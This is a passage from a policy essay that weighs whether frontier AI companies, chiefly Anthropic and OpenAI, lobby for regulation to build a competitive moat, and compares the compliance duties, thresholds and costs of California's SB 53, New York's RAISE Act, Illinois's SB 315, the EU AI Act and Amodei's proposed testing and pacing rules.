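The AI Now Institute, an American research group that wants to curb the power of large technology companies, instead accuses companies of praising regulation in public and then working to shape it into rules they can accept. It has warned, for instance, that audits may strengthen the industry if the companies help define what counts as an audit. Similarly, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

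OpenAI's conduct in Europe supports this version. In 2022 the company told European Union officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and argued against classing general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Time magazine published the document in June 2023, a month after Altman had urged American senators to require licences. OpenAI had asked for less regulation in private than his testimony suggested it wanted. Google and Microsoft had lobbied on the same point, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper changed the law.

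Altman's public position also changed. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. In September 2026 OpenAI changed course again, calling for mandatory national safety rules and endorsing four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile commentary. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy, wrote that the window for AI policy was open and that "we intend to use it". A company that only wanted a licensing moat would have had no reason to spend the intervening years resisting one. The changes better fit a company that follows the politics of the moment, although new evidence of danger could also explain some of them.

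The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 mostly feared this kind of influence. They mentioned the power to set the agenda, ordinary advocacy (13 experts) and companies' control of information (nine). The two versions of the charge predict different lobbying. Incumbents that want a moat should support strict rules that their challengers can't meet, while incumbents that want a free hand should oppose strict rules or push for mild ones instead.

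### Who backed which law

We can compare these predictions with what the companies did in four American disputes. SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk from very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later signed SB 53, a milder transparency law. New York's RAISE Act is a similar law. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years through federal pre-emption, the power of national law to override state law.

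| Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz; trade groups for large technology companies |
| RAISE Act | Anthropic; OpenAI welcomed the final version | Andreessen Horowitz and its political allies |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |

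Most of the largest AI companies opposed the strictest bill, SB 1047, and wanted to stop states from passing others, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the moat argument's first premise. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, an amount they could afford and almost no start-up could.

Anthropic is the main exception. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that it backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. But it also asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047 before Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that the RAISE Act as then drafted was too broad and could burden smaller companies. A company that wanted to burden smaller companies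 would be unlikely to complain about this publicly, although Clark may also have disliked the draft for Anthropic's own sake.

Amodei attacked the ten-year ban in a newspaper article that same month. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was advancing so fast. He preferred a national transparency standard, and thought that if the ban passed without one, neither the states nor the federal government would protect the public. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its bill.

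By 2026 Anthropic wanted more than transparency. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing nine days earlier, so a critic could reasonably question the timing. But the rules would apply only to companies with very large models and either more than 500 million dollars in AI revenue or more than a billion in annual research spending, which are mostly Anthropic's equals. Google and Meta have far more money than Anthropic, so a test that costs all three the same would burden Anthropic most.

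### Money in elections and in Washington

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state AI rules, raised about 125 million dollars in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave 20 million dollars in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

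At the start of the 2026 campaign, the best-known fund against state rules had about six times as much money as Anthropic had given to support safeguards, not counting Meta's money. Meta also spent far more on federal lobbying in 2024, about $24 million compared with less than $2 million for OpenAI and less than $1 million for Anthropic, although Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

These sums rule out the idea that a united industry is asking for strict regulation while start-ups resist, because large companies and venture capitalists paid for much of the resistance. They don't prove that incumbents dislike all regulation. A company can spend heavily against fifty state laws because it wants a single national one, and a national law might also favour large companies.

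The disagreement continued after September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing", but said that a handful of companies should not control AI and asked for broad access to open models. Hassabis backed Amodei's call, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This conduct is hard to reconcile with a working cartel.

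### Anthropic's draft bill

The evidence most awkward for Anthropic is a bill it wrote. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had been showing a draft to congressional staff, and the full 37 pages became public three days later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes the contents. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a model to be halted, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model was about to cause large-scale harm, defined as over a billion dollars of damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluators and incident reports. Critics said those rules included parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

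Six weeks later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he asks for a national minimum that states may exceed. Sacks pointed to the contrast, writing, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?" He added that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious".

The gap is real, and Anthropic had partly admitted it before the essay appeared, when one of its policy staff said the company would revise the language on state law. But the draft is poor evidence for a moat. A government power usable only when disaster is imminent would rarely stop any company's model, including a challenger's. The draft fits AI Now's complaint much better, since Anthropic was offering a limited national rule in return for removing state rules that it might find inconvenient. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the draft stronger in some ways and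 weaker in others than the Frontier Act, another proposed federal law. He thought the draft wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

A more charitable explanation is that lobbyists often draft what they think Congress will pass, while the chief executive may describe what he would like it to pass. Anthropic could have been sincere in both documents, but a legislator still needs to know which one the company will defend when they conflict.

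### What restraint cost

Companies can praise safety without giving anything up, so their sacrifices are better evidence than their statements. Amodei announced in the November essay that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others would follow.

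Anthropic appears to have made a larger sacrifice earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He has also said that Anthropic gave up revenue many times for its mission. These are his own estimates, and outsiders can't see what the company would have earned otherwise.

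The more likely a purely commercial company would be to do the same, the less such acts should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about its lead. Suppose also that a company focused on safety would delay its training run nine times in ten, and one focused on its lead would do so six times in ten, because a short delay does it little harm and wins praise. After the delay, the probability that Anthropic cares mainly about safety rises from 50 per cent to only 60 (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If a company focused on its lead would delay just one time in ten, the probability rises to 90 per cent.

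Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise sales by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost roughly $0.8 billion, which is small compared with the $131 billion or so that the company had in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The delay may do more harm to the company's competitive position, since Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

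The Tech Trenches blogger doubts that Anthropic sacrificed much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and only Anthropic decides when its security work is good enough to begin training. The blogger does believe that something was postponed, because Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading on Nasdaq, Anthropic presented the same delay as leadership on safety.

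The shares rose about 7 per cent that day. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts the company's value when it listed at about 1.5 trillion dollars, so the rise was worth about 100 billion, far more than the delay could have cost. But Anthropic was also joining major share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, and Tech Trenches admits it can't separate the two causes.

The same blog argues that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a fundraising event. But these events were so frequent that a warning issued on a random date would probably have looked well timed. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, published its prospectus on 26 October, released two more models on 9 November and listed on 19 November. More than three-quarters of the days from September through November fell within eleven days of one of those four dates.

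### Ties between Anthropic and its evaluators

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. A Hot Air article alleges that Anthropic, its investors and founders, and people close to Amodei control the institutions available for this work. If that were true, Anthropic would in effect be inspecting its competitors.

Published records confirm some personal ties. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 30 million dollars to OpenAI, where Amodei then worked. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and that Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. METR, the evaluator that Amodei names as an example, separated from a research centre that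 Christiano had founded. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board. He left the trust in 2024.

These ties are close enough that METR and Anthropic should expect questions about them, but they don't amount to control. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A friendship between founders isn't evidence of how METR's staff judge a particular model. Before giving an evaluator legal powers over Anthropic's competitors, a government should examine the evaluator's current grants, contracts and staff shareholdings, which are better evidence of a conflict of interest than old friendships are.

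A more immediate problem is that the company decides what the evaluator may see and publish. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It estimated that models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as before, though the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80 per cent of the speed-up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's finding also supports Amodei's case for a speed limit. METR may be right, but other researchers can't properly check its conclusion without the redacted evidence.

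Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators. If each company chooses a friendly evaluator, the problem that credit-rating agencies had before 2008 could return.

### Too strict, too weak, or merely convenient

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, complained that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. But a start-up like his would almost certainly fall below the thresholds that Anthropic proposed in June. His stronger objection is that Amodei spends pages on how to make AI trustworthy and none on how to ensure that the officials with the power to shut it down are trustworthy.

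Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does think he asks for too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls comparing the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, and had written, "You need to stop the car!" When he learned of the 14-day wait, he revised the 50 to 85. The law Amodei wants would impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

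This criticism bears on motive. A company that only wanted to protect its lead might choose a short wait that sounds responsible and requires little sacrifice. A company that feared both AI and its competitors might choose the same wait, then ask Congress to impose a longer one on everybody. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic says that it won't slow down alone beyond accepting evaluators, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. A company in that position would ask for a law that binds all the companies whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or wanted a moat.

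The details of Amodei's proposals reveal more than his request for regulation does. He proposes that companies should remain liable in court for harm even if they follow the new safety rules, whereas industries that capture their regulators usually want compliance to protect them from lawsuits. But he also wants to block chip sales to China and act against distillation, the training of a model on another model's output. He gives security reasons for both, but cheap Chinese models compete for Anthropic's customers, and these measures would hurt the companies that make them far more than Anthropic.

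The history of American meat inspection, which Malone News uses against the AI companies, suggests that it may be a mistake to look for a single motive. Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because European countries were restricting American meat on health grounds and official inspection helped reopen those markets. When Congress expanded the system in 1906, the packers fought mainly over who would pay, and they got the Treasury to keep paying. Malone News calls this regulatory capture, because smaller packers also had to meet the new requirements. But the packers could want healthier meat, foreign customers and free inspection at the same time, and people who ate the meat could benefit too.

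Anthropic's future lobbying will be easier to observe than motives, because nobody can read Amodei's or Altman's mind and their companies employ thousands of people who disagree with one another. If Congress takes up a frontier AI law, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to decide whether to work to keep the company's legal liability and the states' power to be stricter, or to trade them away for a rule the company prefers.

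## What AI safety laws require, whom they bind and what they cost

The state laws that Anthropic's lobbyists may have to defend are much milder than the debate about them suggests. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require AI companies to describe how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious accidents. None of them lets an official stop a release. If these laws burden challengers more than incumbents, as critics think, the burden must therefore come from reports, audits and fees. Amodei's 2026 proposals would go much further, and the moat argument fits some of them better than any of the state laws.

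### Four laws compared

The three state laws use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definitions.

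The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its own model doesn't.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
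|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue trigger for heavier duties | None | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments | As California, plus register and share the regulator's costs | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
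| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
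| Probably covered today | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, some Chinese developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Same as California | Same as California |

The last row is an estimate because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. New York will reduce the guesswork by publishing a list of registered large developers, under a provision reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

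The European law is the strictest of the four. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or recall a model after release, while the American states can only seek penalties. The European fines are the only ones large enough to matter to a very large company. For a company that takes in $20 billion a year, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent would be $600 million. The alternative ceiling of €15 million exceeds 3 per cent of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine is proportionally higher for small companies.

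These laws also reach foreign companies. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, concludes that the state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". A Chinese company that crossed both thresholds would have the same duties as OpenAI. It might object to being regulated by Illinois, but it would have only a weak ladder argument, because the leading American companies have to comply too.

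Legislators narrowed the laws before the final versions, usually to spare smaller companies. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The threshold had risen to $500 million when the bill became law. The law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and no third-party audits. Illinois later included audits in its own legislation.

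### What the state laws ask of small and large developers

A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but earns only $200 million a year must publish the following when it releases the model in California: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most of this would be on the product page anyway. The company must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report dangers.

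Even these duties carry little enforcement for smaller developers, because in all three states the penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large ones. In California, an employee who suffered retaliation could still sue a smaller developer, but the attorney general couldn't fine that developer for a late incident report under SB 53.

A large developer must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does when they have, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days. It must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

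Each company writes its own framework. This keeps the cost down and avoids repeating what Magna Carta did with cloth, when it made London's habits the rule for everyone. A newcomer with a cheaper way to test its models can put that in its framework. But the same freedom lets a company promise very little. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and doubts that any such reporting rule would be hard for xAI or Meta to game. The best objection to these laws may therefore be that they do too little, rather than that they crush start-ups. Still, a small safety benefit can be worth a small cost, and outsiders can at least hold a company to a public promise.

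New York and Illinois also charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the regulator's expenses, but the provisions don't specify what the shares are based on. Suppose the office costs $8 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay $1 million, the same as Google. If shares were instead proportional to revenue, and the eight companies together took in a trillion dollars, the same company would pay about $4,800. Officials could therefore make the fee slightly favour incumbents or barely affect newcomers, depending on the formula they chose.

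The Illinois audit is the heaviest duty in the three state laws. The auditor must have experience with frontier model safety and access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These conditions address some of the conflicts of interest that credit-rating agencies had before 2008, although the developer still chooses its own auditor. The audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and has adequate internal controls, and it won't establish that a model is safe.

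Complying with the California, New York and Illinois laws costs less than three times as much as complying with one of them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to consider how to combine their compliance programmes for the three states. A company that can report an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day deadline. Compliance would have been much harder for a company with few lawyers if each state had used different definitions.

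### Compliance beside compute

A developer that crosses the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold has already spent about $140 million on computing if it rents Nvidia H100s at $2 an hour. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might sustain 40 per cent of that in a long training run. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours.

The $140 million figure is of the same order of magnitude as the cost threshold in New York's original RAISE Act, which, according to MultiState, covered models that passed both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in compute costs. The figure leaves out failed experiments, data and most salaries, so developing such a model costs more. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest would cost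 more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Compliance is harder to price. The best-known European figures come from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. It estimated that a company without a quality-management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. But the study covered "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. It came before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, and it couldn't include the cost of testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

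To meet its duties in Illinois, a developer might hire ten specialists at $500,000 each, pay its auditor $1 million and owe another $1 million in fees, for a total of $7 million a year. That is 5 per cent of a $140 million training run, or 1.4 per cent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million. These salaries and fees are guesses, and the total omits outside lawyers, senior engineers' time and tests for dangerous abilities, which the leading companies already run but a newcomer might not. Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be only 15 per cent of one training run at the threshold.

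Compute is therefore a much larger barrier than compliance for anyone the state laws cover. Repealing California's SB 53 would not help a start-up that can't raise $140 million for chips, and a start-up that can raise that much can probably also afford a safety team. SB 53 also makes a modest attempt to widen access to compute. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, although the plan depends on funding from the legislature.

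For a cheap model, however, compliance could cost more than the final training run. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that V3, the base model for R1, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at under $6 million, so a $7 million compliance bill would have more than doubled it.

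The height of the threshold matters more for competition than the list of duties. A threshold of 10²⁶ exempts a developer like the DeepSeek of 2024, while a threshold of 10²⁴ would have made the same rules a serious moat. But the higher threshold may also exempt a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed threshold becomes cheaper to cross every year. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $140 million run costs $70 million after two years and $35 million after four. The law then covers companies that couldn't have afforded such a run when legislators wrote it.

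The American policy writer Dean Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually reach smaller firms that "might lack the ability to comply". This is one of his main objections to rules based on models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶. A threshold that moved with the frontier, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would include about 14 to 16 new models a year.

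These are counts of models, and one company can train many, so the number of companies will grow more slowly. The forecast is still a problem for the EU's law, which has no revenue test. A small company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties. The Commission can raise the threshold, and whether the law becomes a moat depends partly on whether it does so in time.

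The drift does less harm in the American states. A small company that crosses 10²⁶ FLOP has only the light duties until its revenue passes $500 million, and cheaper chips don't change its revenue. The original New York rule would instead have stopped covering a run of 10²⁶ FLOP once it cost less than $100 million. That would have protected small developers, but it would also have released large ones as their computing got cheaper.

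From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions so that they still cover "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training starts that the law will apply to them. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature may be too busy to act or see no electoral benefit in exempting AI companies. SB 53 also states that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, so a start-up's exemption may not last.

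A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers learn to do more with less compute. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by about 400 per cent a year. If that is right, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model a year later with a fifth of the compute, and the law would not cover the new model. Raising the threshold to spare small companies would exempt more of these efficient models, and lowering it to include them would bring small companies back under the law.

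In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposes regulating companies instead of models, with transparency duties that depend on how much a developer spends each year on AI research. This would cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing, which counts as small under all three state laws. The duties would also fall on the companies most able to bear the cost. However, the rule would miss a laboratory that could build something dangerous while spending less than the threshold.

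He also complains that older thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main run. The state laws have partly fixed this by counting that later training.

### Mandatory tests and the power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He had supported it earlier because nobody yet knew what the dangers would look like, and a detailed law might have required pointless work while missing the real risks. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed it could find serious weaknesses in computer systems, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

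Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. The testers could be officials or, as in Clark and Hadfield's scheme, private organisations licensed by the government. Developers would also need strong security for their model weights, and would have to hire experts regularly to try to break in.

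Testing is a fixed cost, so it falls harder on smaller covered companies. But Amodei's June thresholds leave out most start-ups, and the companies just above them spend so much on computing that a few million dollars for testing won't decide whether they survive. Security costs could, because a company that must defend its weights against foreign intelligence services needs specialists around the clock, whether it has 200 employees or 20,000. Security is probably the most expensive requirement in the June plan for a newcomer, and it is also one of the hardest to relax, because thieves could steal a dangerous model from whichever company has the weakest security.

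The power to block a release burdens leading developers as well as their challengers. A leader will usually be the first to build a model with an alarming new ability, so it will face the first difficult release decision, before anyone has agreed on how to test for the danger or what would make the model safe enough. A follower that arrives six months later can use the settled test and copy the safeguards that worked. It loses this advantage if the tests stay secret or the safeguards remain the leader's property. Publishing both as far as security allows would make the rule easier for challengers to meet.

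Regulators can also allow a model's release with extra safeguards, such as more training to refuse dangerous requests, instead of banning it or allowing a full release. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this will often be the right choice. For a company with a single product, conditional approval could mean a short setback instead of bankruptcy.

Political favouritism is a more serious worry. An official with the power to block models could use it against a company that the president dislikes. Amodei wants protections against this and would limit the power to the four dangers. An incumbent with good connections in Washington may still do better than an unknown competitor when test results are ambiguous, as results about loss of control often will be.

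### The testing queue

David Sacks confuses the time spent waiting for a test with the time the test takes when he predicts waits of several years, like those for new drugs. Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically needs seven or eight years to pass through the American or European system, but much of that time is spent giving the drug to patients and observing the effects. Testers can question an AI model thousands of times in an afternoon. Some AI tests may take weeks, especially those that involve experts, but there is no obvious reason for them to take years.

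A queue could still form if there were too few testers. Suppose that a test takes a month on average, so one team can handle 12 models a year. If models arrive at random and some tests take much longer than others, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a test begins:

wait in years = arrivals ÷ (capacity × (capacity − arrivals))

| Models arriving each year | Average wait with one team |
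|---|---|
| 6 | 1 month |
| 9 | 3 months |
| 11 | 11 months |

The wait grows slowly at first, then sharply as the team runs out of spare time. At 12 or more models a year, the queue would keep growing. Sacks's fear is therefore reasonable for a small agency with a busy year ahead. But with 11 models a year, adding just one more team to the same queue would cut the average wait from 11 months to about eight days.

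The queue for testing could return if more models cross a fixed compute threshold over time. A tester that can handle a dozen models a year would keep up if the law covered only those closest to the frontier, but would be overwhelmed if it covered every new model above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028. Governments hire slowly, and people who can test frontier models have other well-paid options. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026 but delayed the first audits until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this leaves about a year and a half to build expertise. Mandatory national testing would need at least as much preparation.

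A long queue for testing would hurt an entrant most, since an incumbent can sell its old models while it waits. It would also hurt incumbents, because they release more models. Google's four Gemini 4 releases in the autumn of 2026 might have needed four separate tests. One sensible rule would let each company keep only one model in the queue at a time, so that a newcomer never had to wait behind four from Google. Another would set a deadline, after which the developer could release the model unless the government gave a reason to stop it. A deadline is risky because an overworked tester might let a dangerous model through, so it would be safer to hire enough testers before setting one.

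A badly funded law risks creating a queue for approval, and legislators can judge whether one is likely by looking at the budget. Sacks is right about any bill that requires approval for dozens of models but pays for five testers.

### Embedded evaluators and the waiting period

The five principles in Amodei's November essay are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Infocom reports that the assessments would cover training and internal use as well as public release. The testing resembles the June plan. The last three principles are new, and two of them would burden the leading developers most.

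According to the Indian Express, the embedded evaluators' job is to check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models and how the finished models behave. This is harder to game than a written report, but it also exposes the company's secrets. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, because protecting intellectual property makes such access expensive and annoying to provide.

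A small laboratory may find this more threatening than a large one. If a training trick leaks, Google still has its data centres, customers and brand, while a newcomer's trick may be the main reason investors backed it. Five evaluators would also distract an office of 100 people more than one of 5,000. The moat argument has some force here. The obvious remedies are strict confidentiality and a ban on evaluators moving straight to a competitor, and a smaller company might need only one or two evaluators.

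Under the waiting period, a new model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days, exempts safety research and applies only to models that advance the frontier.

A 75-day wait wouldn't delay a company by 75 days, because its researchers can keep using the old model. Suppose that the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. During the wait, the researchers do 75 days' work at the old speed when they could have done 112.5. They need 25 days at the new speed to make up the missing 37.5. In general,

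delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the new model makes research three times as fast, the delay rises to 50 days, and at ten times as fast, it rises to about 68. The wait delays research little while AI helps researchers only a bit, and much more as the process starts to run away, which is how a safeguard should work.

The rule also sets back whichever company has the best AI research assistant the most, and that company will usually be a leader. The top American companies are so close together that losing a month or two with each new model could put Anthropic behind. If the law exempted models behind the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, followers would lose nothing, so the rule would burden leaders rather than protect them from competition.

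A newcomer with only a weak old model to fall back on would gain more from its new one, so the wait would set it back further if the law did cover it, though it could reduce the loss by renting a better model from someone else. If the law restricted only a model's maker, competitors could rent the new model on the day of its release and use it to speed up their own research while the maker waited, which would tempt the maker to delay the release. Congress would have to decide whether the wait also covers customers who build AI, and a wait for customers would be hard to enforce.

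The fifth principle would let the government block training or use when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. Like the common cap on compute discussed earlier, it would stop whichever developer reaches the limits first. It could become a moat if only the leading developers knew how to build the required safeguards, or if they influenced the limits. Brivael Le Pogam's complaint about unaccountable officials applies most strongly here, because somebody has to decide what counts as enough progress. Amodei calls his proposals only "an early outline".

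### Where the moat argument fits

Stricter rules don't always make bigger moats, though people on both sides tend to assume they do. The waiting period is one counterexample, and a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders is a more extreme one. It would ban "superintelligent" AI altogether, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. This would be the harshest rule in the debate, but it wouldn't protect OpenAI from start-ups, because it would forbid what the leading companies most want to build.

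A voluntary scheme can be worse for challengers. Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised by the government, should certify AI developers that choose to join, and that certified developers should be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. If certification is expensive, a large company can buy this protection while a small one remains exposed. Customers may also notice which companies are certified. Ball tries to limit the problem by letting several private bodies compete on cost, among other things, which might work if enough developers seek certification to support them.

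The moat argument is weak against the three state laws because they barely affect companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and a company just above that line spends far more on computing than on compliance. The argument is stronger against the European threshold, which could reach many smaller developers unless the Commission raises it, and against mandatory testing by an agency with too few testers. It also has some force against strict security rules and embedded evaluators, though a small company with a dangerous model may need that supervision as much as a large one does.

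In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any new measure to avoid both putting cautious laboratories at a disadvantage and concentrating power in a few companies. A 90-day wait for the leading companies would easily avoid concentrating power, but it would avoid penalizing caution only if all of them had to wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait therefore can't substitute for a law.

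## Open-weight models and the dispute over restricting them

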